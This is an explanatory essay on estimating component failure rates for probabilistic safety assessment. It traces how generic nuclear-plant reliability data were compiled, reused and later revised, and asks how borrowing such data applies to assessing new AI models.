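# Estimating the reliability of new AI components from failure data on earlier systems

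## What a failure rate is and how a safety assessment uses a borrowed one

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), also called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), calculates how often a system will suffer an accident from the probabilities of component failures and other events. Engineers have applied it to many systems, including nuclear plants and spacecraft. The calculation needs a failure probability for every component, even those that nobody has operated for long. For a new pump, circuit or rocket motor, the analyst usually takes that probability from earlier equipment of the same general kind. People who assess AI systems now have the same problem, because a newly trained model has no service record. Some have tried to use incident records, benchmark scores or the conversations of an earlier model instead.

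A component, in this setting, is any part of the system that the analyst treats as a single unit without modelling what happens inside it. An AI component is a trained model, with its tools and safeguards, treated in this way as one part of a larger system. A failure mode is one particular way in which a component can fail. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, a compilation of data from US nuclear plants, give the example of a pump that fails to start or fails to run. These two modes call for different kinds of figure:

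- The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails when called upon once. It suits the pump that fails to start.
- The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or 100,000 responses. It suits the pump that starts and then stops.

Exposure is the number of hours, miles, demands or conversations in which a failure could have occurred. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, so a count of failures alone does not measure reliability.

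An analyst who knows how long a task lasts can turn a failure rate into a probability of failure. If a pump must run for 24 hours and fails at a constant rate of 0.00001 per hour, the chance that it stops during the day is 1 − e^(−0.00001 × 24), or about 0.00024. Assuming a constant rate also lets the analyst add up running time across units, so that twenty pumps running for 1,000 hours each count the same as one pump running for 20,000 hours. Real equipment often fails more in its early life and again as it ages, so a rate measured in the years between will understate how often a new unit fails.

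A new component has no recorded failures and very little exposure, so dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate of zero, which is not credible. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describe pessimistic estimates for this situation, including an upper confidence limit calculated from the component's own record. After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on a constant rate is about 3/t. To support a claim of 0.00001 per hour this way, one unit would have to run without failure for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years. The alternative is to use data from similar equipment, which Atwood and Vaurio note often gives a more accurate answer than starting from a prior that assumes almost nothing. This is the main argument for borrowing data, and it depends heavily on how similar the equipment is.

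### What a fault tree does with the figure

Analysts commonly combine component figures in a fault tree. They start from the accident, called the top event, and work back to the component failures that could cause it. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does.

Suppose that a tank loses its cooling only if both its pumps fail to start, and that a table of earlier pumps gives each a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the true figure for this make of pump is 0.03, the chance is 0.0009, so a threefold error in each input becomes a ninefold error in the result. With three pumps, the result would be off by a factor of 27. The errors do not cancel because the analyst took both figures from the same line of the table,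 so both are too low. If the table's figure were instead three times too high, the calculated chance that both fail would be nine times too high.

The effect of an error in a component's figure depends on where the component sits in the tree. Had the failure of either pump been enough to lose cooling, the error would have raised the probability from about 0.020 to 0.059, close to threefold. In a larger tree, the analyst looks for the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of component failures that cause the top event. When the probabilities of these sets are small, their sum approximates the total probability. If the two pumps share a valve that fails with probability 0.0002, the cut sets are the pair of pumps and the valve alone, and the total is about 0.0003. Tripling the pump figures raises it to 0.0011, while tripling the valve figure raises it only to 0.0007.

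Independence is also an assumption, and it can matter more than the figure itself. Suppose 0.01 is correct, but one pump failure in twenty has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a wrong setting that the same technician made on each. The chance of losing both is about 0.0006, six times the result of multiplying 0.01 by itself. Two copies of one language model that check the same document are unlikely to fail independently, since whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause an error in the other.

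### Combining borrowed data with new data

Once the component has been in use for a while, the analyst can use Bayes' theorem to combine two kinds of data. Generic data are failure figures from many earlier systems or studies, and system-specific data come from the system under assessment. The analyst expresses the generic data as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the failure rate, and then updates it with the system-specific data to obtain the posterior.

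The usual prior for a failure rate λ is a gamma distribution with shape a and a second parameter b, measured here in hours. Its mean is a/b, and its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The probability of seeing x failures in t hours is proportional to λ^x e^(−tλ). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is another gamma distribution, with shape a + x and second parameter b + t. The update adds the new failures to a and the new hours to b, so a and b behave much like failures and hours that the analyst had already seen.

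A prior with shape 0.5 and 50,000 hours has a mean of 0.5/50,000, or 0.00001 failures per hour. If the new component then fails twice in its first 20,000 hours, the posterior has shape 2.5 and 70,000 hours, and its mean is 2.5/70,000, or about 0.000036 per hour. The new data alone would give 2/20,000, or 0.0001 per hour.

| | Shape | Hours | Mean failures per hour | Middle 90% of the distribution |
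|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00000004 to 0.000038 |
| Posterior | 2.5 | 70,000 | 0.000036 | 0.000008 to 0.000079 |
| New data alone | – | 20,000 | 0.0001 | – |

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. The prior contributes 50,000 of the 70,000 hours, so it has a weight of five sevenths and pulls the posterior mean down to about a third of the observed rate. The observed rate of 0.0001 lies outside the middle 90% of the posterior.

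The 50,000 hours are often calculated from a published mean rather than logged on earlier pumps. Where generic data exist only in summary form, Atwood and Vaurio use a constrained noninformative prior, which keeps the published mean and otherwise assumes as little as it can. For a failure rate, this is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5, and dividing 0.5 by the mean gives the hours. The earlier record might have covered millions of hours, but the analyst deliberately discards most of that weight because other people's pumps are only a rough guide to this one. A less cautious analyst might keep the same mean but use shape 5 and 500,000 hours. The same two failures would then raise the estimate only to 7/520,000, or about 0.000013, and a reader who saw just the final number would hardly know that anything had gone wrong.

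Assessors therefore have reason to check whether the prior and the new data are compatible before accepting any posterior. The prior implies a probability for every possible number of failures in the next 20,000 hours. With shape 0.5 and 50,000 hours, the chance of no failures is (50,000/70,000)^0.5, or about 0.845. The chance of exactly one is 0.5 × (20,000/70,000) × 0.845, or about 0.121. That leaves only about a 3.4% chance of two or more, which is what happened. The prior may therefore not fit the component, and the posterior mean of 0.000036 may be a compromise between a figure that describes the component and one that does not.

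A 3.4% result does not prove a mismatch, because an analyst who checked a hundred components that the prior described well should expect about three such results by chance. It makes sense to look at the two failures and at how this pump differs from the earlier ones. A pass is weaker evidence of a match than a 3.4% result is of a mismatch. A component with a true rate of 0.0001, ten times the prior mean, would have about a 14% chance of running for 20,000 hours without a failure, and if it did, the update would lower its estimated rate to 0.000007.

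Probabilities of failure on demand are updated the same way, with a beta distribution in place of the gamma. Ma and colleagues publish beta distributions for demands and gamma distributions for rates as inputs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plant risk models. A beta prior with parameters 0.5 and 49.5 has a mean of 0.5/50 = 0.01. Observing one failure in 50 demands raises the mean to 1.5/100 = 0.015.

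The spread of the prior also affects the estimated chance that both pumps in the fault tree fail. If the same uncertain figure applies to both, the analyst has to average the square of the probability, which is always larger than the square of the average. For the beta prior with mean 0.01, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.00029, nearly three times the 0.0001 from multiplying the means. Uncertainty about a borrowed figure therefore raises the estimated risk of a redundant system, even when the figure is right on average.

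### Why software and AI models can have a failure probability

Unlike a pump, software does not corrode, clog or crack, and a conventional program that receives the same input in the same state will normally return the same output. A failure rate can therefore seem meaningless for software, because a program either contains a fault or does not.

Software failures involve chance because a faulty program fails only when it receives an input that triggers the fault, and nobody knows in advance when the next such input will arrive. How often this happens depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs or conditions that a component encounters in use, with the frequency of each. If one input in 10,000 triggers the fault, the program has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001. If the same program is used somewhere else, where one input in 100 triggers the fault, the probability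 is 0.01. A failure probability for software therefore depends on both the program and its use, and it makes no sense to quote it without the operational profile.

Language models usually add another source of chance. They produce text in small pieces, and the system normally draws each piece at random from a probability distribution that the model computes. The same prompt can therefore lead to an acceptable answer nine times and an unacceptable one the tenth. Operators can turn this sampling off, or nearly off, and the main source of chance is then variation in the inputs, as it is for conventional software. With sampling on, the overall failure probability is the sum, over all prompts, of each prompt's frequency multiplied by the chance that the model fails on it.

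A hypothetical case shows how sensitive this sum can be to the share of hostile prompts. Suppose that 99.9% of prompts are ordinary and the model fails on one in a million of them, while 0.1% are hostile and it fails on one in 100 of those. The total is about 1.1 failures per 100,000 responses, nearly all of them on hostile prompts. If the hostile share rises to 1%, the same model's failure rate rises to about 10 per 100,000, roughly nine times as high.

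The analogy with pumps is limited because people routinely search for conditions that make a language model fail and then repeat them on purpose, which nobody does with pumps. Someone who finds a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer and sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, if the attempts are independent. A failure rate can still describe such use, but only for a stated amount of attacker effort.

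### What reuse assumes

An assessor who applies one system's failure rate to another assumes that the component is the same, that both records define "failure" the same way, and that the conditions of use are alike. In practice, none of these assumptions holds exactly, so the assessor has to judge how far off each one is.

Whether two pump records describe the same component depends partly on what each counts as part of the pump. A record that includes the motor and its circuit breaker will show more pump failures than one that leaves them out. The design may also have changed, with a new seal or a different supplier. An AI developer that releases a new model has often changed far more than a seal, since further training can alter behaviour on any input, and keeping the same product name doesn't indicate how much has changed. Analysts can discount a predecessor's record (that of the earlier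 system, software release or model) by counting each of its hours as a fraction of an hour, but they then have to justify the fraction.

Definitions of failure vary. If one plant logs a pump as failed when it takes 40 seconds to reach full flow and another logs it as slow, the two will report different failure rates for identical pumps. For language models, the definition often depends on the grader's instructions. One evaluator may count any answer that contains dangerous information, while another counts only answers that would help someone cause harm. The unit of exposure also has to match. One failure per 100,000 responses is roughly one per 10,000 conversations if a conversation has ten responses.

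A failure rate also depends on the conditions of use, so a rate from pumps that move clean water will be too low for pumps that move seawater. With AI, the conditions may change because the component has improved. Users are likely to give a more capable model harder tasks and trust it with more, so an evaluator cannot assume that the old operational profile will still apply. The gamma update does not account for any of these differences. It gives the same posterior whether the prior came from an identical pump in identical water or from something quite different, and the consistency check can reveal a mismatch only after the new component has built up its own record.

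## How generic failure data for nuclear plants were compiled and passed on

The Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, was the first probabilistic safety assessment of nuclear power plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it in 1975. Its analysts needed failure figures for pumps, valves, relays and many other parts, but commercial reactors had little operating history. They assembled a table of generic figures that assessors were still copying, updating and comparing with their own results more than a decade later. *Component Reliability Data for Use in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Tomic, 1988), a compilation for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes where those figures came from and how they reached later collections.

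### The figures in the Reactor Safety Study

The analysts gathered data from the US Navy and Air Force, NASA, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, general industry and test reactors. One source was a 1962 set of failure rates for military hardware. Their statistics for commercial reactors came mainly from one year, 1972, when plants reported about 700 failures. Of these, 303 were safety-related and came from the 17 plants that had operated all year. That is about 18 failures per plant across all component types, so for many types the nuclear data can have included only a few failures or none.

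For each type of component, the analysts plotted the figures from different sources, which generally agreed only to within a factor of 10 to 100. They judged how much weight to give each point and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. Where nuclear plant experience existed, they used it as the main basis for the range or as a check on it. They wanted only order-of-magnitude accuracy, so they rounded the ends of each range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. They gave mechanical and electrical clutches the same range, 0.0001 to 0.001 failures per demand. For the rate at which electrical clutches disengage too early, they had only industrial and military experience, and they gave a range of 0.1 to 10 failures per million hours.

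The analysts treated each range as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the failure rate follows a normal curve. The two ends of the range determine the distribution. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, and the error factor is the upper end divided by the median. For the clutch, the median is about 0.0003 and the error factor is about 3.

Reviewers later concluded that several of the ranges were too narrow. The analysts who assessed the Zion plant in Illinois in 1981 kept the end points but treated them as the middle 60% of the distribution. On a lognormal distribution, this raises an error factor of 3 to about 8.6 and an error factor of 10 to about 90.

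### Why assessors kept borrowing

Tomic collected about 1,000 records from 21 sources, including WASH-1400, and copied them without adjustment. He accepts that failure data from the plant under assessment would be most appropriate. His argument for generic data is that a single plant has rarely operated long enough, or recorded enough failures, to supply every figure "in a statistically meaningful way".

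A circuit breaker at an old pressurised-water reactor had worked all 72 times it was called on. From that record alone, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure is about 0.04, some 60 times the generic mean of 0.00065, so the record was too short to show whether the breaker was excellent or poor. Tomic included this plant only as an illustration, because the IAEA could not verify its data. The Shoreham plant in New York had no operating history when analysts assessed it, so they took each figure from summaries of US event reports if they could. Otherwise they used General Electric's records of its own reactors, WASH-1400 or a standard published by the electrical engineers' institute, the IEEE, in that order.

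A plant's own records also have faults. Tomic describes repair orders that stayed open for months or named the wrong component, and tests in which nobody recorded how many attempts it took to start a machine. These faults are reasons to combine plant data with generic data, though many generic figures came from the same kind of records.

Gentillon (1991) prepared a new set of generic figures, *Component Failure Data Handbook*, for the NRC at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory. Earlier sets for NRC-sponsored assessments had relied largely on expert judgement, and the aim was to use operating experience instead. Gentillon took failure counts and exposure from nine plant assessments and six other sources, left out WASH-1400, and used non-nuclear data mainly to fill gaps. The plant records dated mostly from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the handbook described equipment as it had performed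 roughly a decade before publication.

### One damper, from source to source

The cooling fans inside Zion's containment building have dampers that open and close the air ducts. To estimate how often a damper would fail to operate, the Zion analysts started with a prior for air-operated valves. They took its mean from a summary of event reports that US plants had filed with the NRC, and its spread from the WASH-1400 range for such valves. They then updated the prior with Zion's own record of three failures in 1,150 demands (0.0026 per demand), which gave an estimate of 0.0019. Tomic entered this estimate in the IAEA's collection as a figure for dampers. He named the valves and gave the count in his comment line, but an analyst who copied only the number would not have known that it relied on valve data.

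Gentillon went back to the count. The handbook's mean for this kind of damper is 0.0030, which is what Zion's record gives if half a failure is added to the three (3.5/1,150). Leaving out the valves raised the figure by more than half. The new entry had a different weakness, which was that it relied on one record from one plant. Its upper bound of 0.0061 accounts for the uncertainty of estimating from three failures at Zion, but not for differences between Zion's dampers and those at other plants.

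Other entries in the handbook combine many records:

| Component and failure | Records | Median | Mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 76 | 0.0040 | 0.0053 | 0.014 |
| Motor-driven pump fails to start, per demand | 81 | 0.0027 | 0.0041 | 0.012 |
| Motor-driven pump fails to run, per million hours | 97 | 9.3 | 35 | 140 |
| Damper fails to operate, per demand | 1 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0061 |

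Nuclear plants rely on diesel generators for power when the grid fails, so the first row matters a great deal to their assessments. The handbook puts the chance that a generator fails to start at about 1 in 190 on average, with an upper bound of about 1 in 70. For running pumps, the mean failure rate is nearly four times the median, because a minority of high rates pulls it up. An analyst who used the median where the model needed a mean would understate the failure rate by a factor of almost four.

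### How several plants' records become one distribution

The simplest way to combine data from different plants is to add up all their failures and all their exposure. This is called pooling, and it assumes that every plant has the same failure rate. If the rates differ, pooling gives a precise estimate of an average that may not fit any particular plant.

The alternative is to estimate how the rates vary, in what the literature calls a population variability distribution. A common version works as follows:

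1. Each plant has its own failure rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and second parameter b.
2. Given its rate, a plant's number of failures in t hours varies by chance.
3. Averaging over the possible rates gives the probability of any record in terms of a and b alone. The chance of no failures in t hours, for instance, is (b/(b + t))^a.
4. The analyst multiplies these probabilities across all the plants and finds the a and b that make the product largest.

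The fitted distribution can then serve as the prior for a plant outside the sample. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from data on other plants instead of the analyst's judgement.

A record that Tomic copied from the Swedish Reliability Data Book shows how much the two approaches can differ. It covers 918 control rod drives, the motors that push control rods into the core, at seven boiling-water reactors. The population here consists of individual drives rather than plants. The drives failed 84 times in 126,453 demands, a rate of 0.00066 per demand. Pooling would put the rate between about 0.00055 and 0.00079 with 90% probability. The Swedish analysts fitted a beta distribution with parameters 0.0791 and 119, which has the same mean but a 95th percentile of 0.0039, about five times the top of the pooled range.

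The fitted distribution implies that most drives hardly ever fail and a few fail fairly often. Its median is below one in a million. The average drive had only about 138 demands, too few to confirm that figure, so it depends on the choice of a beta curve. The upper part of the distribution is more useful in practice. The updated estimate would be about 0.0003 for a drive with no failures in 138 demands and about 0.0042, or 14 times as much, for a drive with one. Under pooling, a single failure would hardly change the estimate for either drive.

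A distribution of this kind describes real differences between drives or plants, which would remain even if analysts knew every rate exactly. It also describes ignorance, because an analyst with no data on a particular plant does not know where in the population that plant lies. The plant's own record gradually reduces this ignorance, while data from more plants only make the shape of the population clearer. The argument also holds only if the new plant could plausibly have belonged to the sample, which may not be true if its equipment is of a new design.

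Gentillon's method compares the spread between sources with the spread expected from chance alone, and treats the excess as real variation. It can go wrong when there are few sources, because if two uncertain estimates happen to lie close together, the method gives almost no variation. The handbook therefore raises the smallest error factors to 1.5. Sources with long exposure also dominate the result. In the handbook's plots, many individual estimates lie outside the combined range, particularly above it, often because they come from plants with little exposure.

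One of the handbook's rules for selecting data probably also narrowed the ranges. Gentillon excluded outliers on the plots if nobody could explain them. An unexplained outlier may come from a faulty record, but it may also come from a plant that really had poor equipment or maintenance. Excluding such a plant's figure understates the variation across the industry, which the ranges were meant to describe.

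Differences between plants can also look like differences between types of equipment. According to the handbook, pumps that normally run are generally less likely to fail to start than pumps on standby. But its figures for motor-driven pumps of unspecified design show the opposite, with 0.0092 for normally running pumps and 0.0029 for standby pumps. All six records for the running pumps came from one plant, so that plant's practices may explain the difference.

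### Why sources give different figures for the same component

The IAEA's *Survey of Ranges of Component Reliability Data* (1989) plotted the figures in Tomic's collection against each other in about 70 charts covering 20 types of component. Figures for the same component and failure mode differed substantially, "perhaps by up to two orders of magnitude". A hundredfold difference is far larger than the range most of the sources gave for their own figures.

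Some of the difference comes from how sources express their results. The charts mix means, medians and "best estimates", and for a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. Sources also differ in whether they express failure to start as a rate per hour or a probability per demand. To compare them, the IAEA multiplied hourly rates by half the time between tests, assuming that a fault arises on average midway between two tests. For standby safety equipment it assumed monthly tests, so it multiplied by 360 hours. If a plant tested its pumps every three months, the converted figure would be a third of the correct value.

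Sources also differ in what they count as part of a component. Tomic ranks unclear component boundaries as the most important problem in using generic data, ahead of failure modes, operating modes and environment. Few of his sources define their boundaries fully. The Swedish data book does this best, with sketches showing the boundaries of almost every component. Some experts told Tomic that boundaries were the main reason figures varied. He thought this went too far, but he warned that including or omitting a diesel's lubricating oil system, or a pump's circuit breaker, could change a failure rate by orders of magnitude.

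Two sets of US event reports in his collection show roughly how large the effect is. Plants reported 1,103 pump faults between 1972 and 1980. In 552 of them, the fault was in the pump unit itself, including its motor. The other 551 were "command faults", in which a problem outside the boundary, such as a missing power supply or signal, kept the pump from working. Including them doubles the count. For control rods in pressurised-water reactors that failed to move during tests or power changes, the failure rate was 0.000031 per demand without command faults and 0.00076 with them, about 25 times as high.

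If the borrowed pump figure includes the circuit breaker and the fault tree also lists the breaker separately, the assessment counts the breaker's failures twice. If neither includes the breaker, the assessment omits those failures. Gentillon set a standard boundary for pumps that includes the motor, the breaker and the control circuits, but also accepted data from sources that did not use that boundary.

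Differences in how sources define failure cause similar problems. Tomic found more than 100 names for failure modes in his sources and reduced them to 26. Many differed only in wording, but some differed in substance. One set of diesel generator data counted any failure in the first 30 minutes of running as a failure to start, which raises the estimate for failure to start and lowers the estimate for failure while running. Most data on running failures in standby equipment come from tests that last about an hour, yet analysts often apply the resulting rate to much longer periods of operation. The tests are also done in normal conditions, while the assessment may concern a pump that has to work in the heat and pressure of an accident. WASH-1400 gave separate figures for pumps in those conditions, but most later sources did not.

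The IAEA did not try to explain the differences it had plotted, and it strongly discouraged readers from using its ranges without studying the original sources. The advice was sensible because a hundredfold range could reflect real differences between plants, differences in definition, or both.

### Whether agreement between sources confirms a figure

Agreement between handbooks is much weaker evidence that their figures are right if the figures were copied from one handbook to another. Tomic concludes that every one of his sources that does not rely fully on operating experience depends to some degree on WASH-1400.

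In April 1982, specialists met at the NRC for two days and estimated failure rates for about 40 types of component. A later guide compared these estimates with an existing set of generic figures. Most of them agreed, and the rest differed by a factor of three or less. But the specialists knew the published tables, and Tomic thinks that some of them had probably helped to write other tables. The existing set was not an independent check either, because according to Gentillon it contained figures that another programme had obtained from a consensus of experts. Tomic says that expert opinion has several times agreed very well with operating experience, so the estimates may have been good, but the agreement between the two sets adds little evidence of that. The existing set later became a major source of generic data for the NRC's NUREG-1150 studies of reactor risk.

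The NRC used another collection for the same reactor studies. Its compilers reviewed many earlier sources, but they took the mean for each component from just one source rather than combining several.

Sources that rely on operating experience can overlap too. Analysts of the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania found generally good agreement between General Electric's data, WASH-1400 and figures from US event reports. Plants with General Electric reactors also filed event reports, so some failures probably appear in both General Electric's data and the event-report figures. Gentillon left out the published summaries of event reports because plants did not report consistently and the summaries gave only rough estimates of the number of demands. But the handbook includes data from the Zion and Indian Point assessments, whose analysts had used event reports as their main source of information on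 failures. The Indian Point analysts justified this by saying that their station had to report every significant event affecting safety.

Double counting makes a figure look more certain than it is. By the handbook's calculation, the error factor is 2.0 for a record with four failures and 1.4 for one with 20. If five sources each contribute the same four failures and the same exposure to a pooled estimate, the error factor falls from 2.0 to 1.4 without any new evidence. Gentillon took care to avoid this, and used the plants' raw counts because their updated figures would have reintroduced the old priors.

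Control rods allow a rough test of how much agreement is worth. The rods absorb neutrons, and in an emergency shutdown they must enter the core within seconds. Tomic's collection contains six figures for the chance that a rod fails to insert on demand:

| Source | Failures per demand | What the figure relies on |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (median) | 0.0001 | US nuclear experience and judgement |
| US event reports, boiling-water reactors | 0.000054 | Failures reported from 1972 to 1978, estimated demands |
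| US event reports, pressurised-water reactors | 0.000040 | Failures reported from 1972 to 1978, estimated demands |
| Swedish data book, hydraulic shutdown | 0.000028 | 1 failure in 36,091 demands |
| German Risk Study | 0.00007 | No failures in about 14,000 insertions |
| Old pressurised-water reactor | 0.00003 | Generic mean of 0.000033, then no failures in 1,150 demands |

All six estimates lie within a factor of four of each other, compared with hundredfold differences elsewhere, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The last estimate adds almost nothing, because it is the generic mean barely changed by 1,150 demands without a failure. WASH-1400 and the event reports both draw on US plants in 1972, so they are not fully independent. The German figure is about what one failure in 14,000 insertions would give, but no failures were observed, so the true probability could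 be anywhere from zero to about 0.0002.

That leaves the Swedish record as the clearest independent check on the American figures. If all the Swedish drives had the same probability of failure, one failure in 36,091 demands would be compatible with a probability of about 0.000005 to 0.0001 per demand. The American figures all fall within that range, though WASH-1400's is close to the top. The Swedish record therefore supports their order of magnitude but is too small to show which is most accurate.

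## What later operating records showed about the nuclear figures

The NRC published NUREG/CR-6928 in 2007 to replace ageing figures in its plant risk models. Steven Eide, Thomas Wierman and other analysts, mostly at the Idaho National Laboratory, prepared this first edition of the compilation, which Ma and colleagues later updated. Its control rod record is much larger than the Swedish one, with two failures of control rod drives in 189,536 demands from the late 1980s and early 1990s. That record is compatible with a probability of about 0.000003 to 0.00003 per demand. The WASH-1400 median of 0.0001 is well above that range, the two figures from American event reports are somewhat above it, and the Swedish figure is just inside it. The comparison is approximate because the newer count is for the drive mechanism, while the older figures are for any failure of a rod to insert.

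Most of the other nuclear comparisons show a difference in the same direction. Eide (2003), in *Historical perspective on failure rates for US commercial reactor components*, compared recent failure rates with those from the 1970s and 1980s, which most public databases still relied on. Many of the recent rates were lower.

The 2007 team took most of its data from EPIX, a database to which all US commercial plants report equipment failures. It generally used the years 1998 to 2002, because a longer period would have included older performance and a shorter one too few failures. The team produced figures for 51 types of component and 171 combinations of type and failure mode. EPIX supplied 144 of the 171, and studies of reactor protection systems supplied 20. The other seven came from a database compiled for the Savannah River nuclear site, with data from the late 1980s. The team still did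 some borrowing between components. It had too little data on combustion turbines that ran for more than an hour, so it gave them the diesel generators' failure rate.

### How far the figures fell

The longest comparison is for diesel generators. Estimates for about 1970 put the chance that a generator would fail to start at 0.038, and the chance that it would fail during an eight-hour run at 0.10. The figures for 1998 to 2002 are 0.0045 and 0.013, about an eighth of the earlier ones. The team found similar falls for pumps. For motor-operated valves, its figure of 0.0011 is about a third of previous estimates.

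A Korean utility made a comparison with a less distant starting point. Jeon, Na and Shin (2014), in *Evaluation of Component Failure Data of the Operating Nuclear Power Plants*, describe how Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power had relied on figures that the US Electric Power Research Institute published for designers of advanced reactors. Those figures came from American plants between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. Jeon and colleagues compared them with the 2007 figures:

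| Component and failure | Older source | 1998–2002 data | Old figure divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generator fails to start, per demand | 0.014 | 0.0074 | 1.9 |
| Diesel generator fails to run, per million hours | 2,400 | 848 | 2.8 |
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start, per demand | 0.0030 | 0.0019 | 1.6 |
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to run, per million hours | 150 | 5.8 | 26 |
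| Standby turbine-driven pump fails to start, per demand | 0.015 | 0.0095 | 1.6 |
| Standby turbine-driven pump fails to run, per million hours | 300 | 74 | 4.1 |
| Normally running motor-driven pump fails to start, per demand | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.6 |
| Normally running motor-driven pump fails to run, per million hours | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Motor-operated valve fails to open or close, per demand | 0.0040 | 0.0011 | 3.7 |
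| Check valve fails to open, per demand | 0.00020 | 0.000013 | 15 |
| Check valve fails to close, per demand | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 9.6 |
| Chiller fails to start, per demand | 0.0060 | 0.0098 | 0.6 |
| Chiller fails to run, per million hours | 10 | 94 | 0.1 |
| Normally running fan fails to start, per demand | 0.0006 | 0.0018 | 0.3 |
| Normally running fan fails to run, per million hours | 10 | 11 | 0.9 |

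Ten of the 15 figures fell and five rose. The largest falls are much larger than chance could produce. At the older rates, the motor-operated valves in the new data would have failed about 930 times in 232,264 demands, but they failed 244 times. The check valves would have failed to open about eight times in 38,550 demands, but had no such failures.

### Better equipment, changed definitions or a poor first estimate

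An old rate and a new one can differ for three reasons. The equipment or its maintenance may have improved, the compilers may have changed what they counted or how they averaged it, or the old figure may have been wrong. The table contains clear examples of the second reason. The older source had a single rate for pumps that stop while running. The 2007 team gave standby pumps one rate for the first hour and another for later hours, because Eide's 2003 comparison had found that the first-hour rate was about 15 times as high for several types of component. Jeon and colleagues then counted first-hour failures as failures to start, to fit their own models. The 26-fold fall for standby pumps therefore compares a rate for all hours with a rate that excludes the first hour, when failures are most frequent.

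A fairer comparison uses the chance that a pump fails at some point in a 24-hour task. That chance is 0.0030 + 24 × 0.00015, or about 0.0066, with the older figures and 0.0020 with the newer ones, a fall of a little more than threefold.

Some of the rises in the table are also partly due to how the figures were calculated and which equipment they cover. Across all plants, normally running fans failed to start 18 times in 24,024 demands, or 0.00075 per demand, which is close to the older figure of 0.0006. The published mean is 0.0018 because the team fitted a distribution across plants, which gives more weight to plants with few demands than pooling does. For normally running pumps, the pooled rate is 0.0018 and the published mean is 0.0022. The older figure of 0.0013 covered only one kind of running pump, which supplies cooling water to other components, while the newer figure covers all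 of them.

The rise for chillers looks real. They failed to start 66 times in 6,483 demands, compared with about 39 expected from the older figure. When Jeon and colleagues added the records of Korean plants, their estimate rose further, to 0.018.

Improvement is harder to establish, because it requires a data series that uses the same definitions throughout. The NRC has one for unplanned reactor shutdowns. In the most common category, shutdowns were less than a third as frequent at the end of the 1990s as in the late 1980s. Shutdowns are hard to miscount, so this is good evidence that plants were running more reliably, although it does not show which components had improved. Jeon and colleagues credit the lower component rates to American maintenance practice, especially the Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor how well their maintenance works. They may be right, but every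 plant in the data was subject to the rule, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from that of new equipment or different reporting.

The diesel generator figure probably fell partly because the estimate for about 1970 was too high when analysts made it, or because they counted failures differently. Gentillon's figure for a failure to start, mostly from records of the 1970s and early 1980s, was 0.0053. That is a seventh of the estimate for about 1970, but only slightly above the 0.0045 for 1998 to 2002. If improvement explained the whole fall, diesel generators would have become seven times as reliable within about a decade and then hardly changed for twenty years, which is less likely.

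The 2007 team reviewed the documents behind its historical comparisons and believed that the definitions were consistent, which makes a poor estimate a more likely explanation than a change in counting. But the older source in the Korean comparison gives 0.014 for a later period than Gentillon's. Part of that difference may come from failures in the first hour, which Jeon and colleagues included in the new figure they compared with it. An analyst could find that diesel generators had improved by a factor of eight, two or almost one, depending on which older source they chose.

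Analysts can usually tell when two figures differ because of a change of definition, since they can recalculate one figure using the other's definition. They can seldom tell whether reliability improved or the first estimate was poor. For that they would need a record from the time of the original estimate, compiled with the same definitions, and the original analysts would probably have used such a record if it had existed.

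In 1978 a review group that the NRC had appointed, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, also could not tell whether WASH-1400's accident probabilities were too high or too low. It did conclude that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. WASH-1400 rounded its error factors to 3 or 10, and an error factor of 3 allows for a true value down to a third of the median, so an eightfold fall is well outside that range. But a range meant for the plants of 1975 need not contain the right figure for 2000, so the later data do not prove the Lewis group right. The hundredfold differences that the IAEA found between sources support the group's conclusion more strongly, because many of those sources described plants of roughly the same period.

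The old figures for maintenance, by contrast, were too low. A component cannot respond to an emergency while it is out of service for testing or repair, so assessments include the fraction of time it spends out of service. The NRC's NUREG-1150 studies used estimates from around 1980 that were well below what plants recorded around 1990, and the 2007 team could not explain why the estimates were so low. By 2002 to 2004, the fraction had fallen to about half its 1990 level. For most diesel generators it was then 0.013, so a generator was about as likely to be out of service when needed as to fail during an eight-hour run.

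### Tests compared with real demands

The newer figures may be too low for emergencies. For most failure modes, more than 95% of the EPIX data come from tests and routine operation, but safety assessments usually deal with equipment that has to start without warning. The 2007 team therefore compared its figures with separate data, mostly from unplanned demands, that other analysts had extracted from event reports. Of the 15 comparisons the team could make, eight showed a statistically significant difference, and in all eight the failure rate was higher in the event-report data.

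Standby motor-driven pumps, for example, failed to start six times in 964 demands. That gives an estimate of 0.0067, compared with 0.0015 from EPIX. The largest well-supported gap was for turbine-driven pumps after the first hour, with three failures in 2,820 hours in the event reports and none in 6,803 hours in EPIX. When the team left out failures that operators had quickly corrected from the control room, it could make 11 comparisons, and five still showed significantly higher rates in the event reports.

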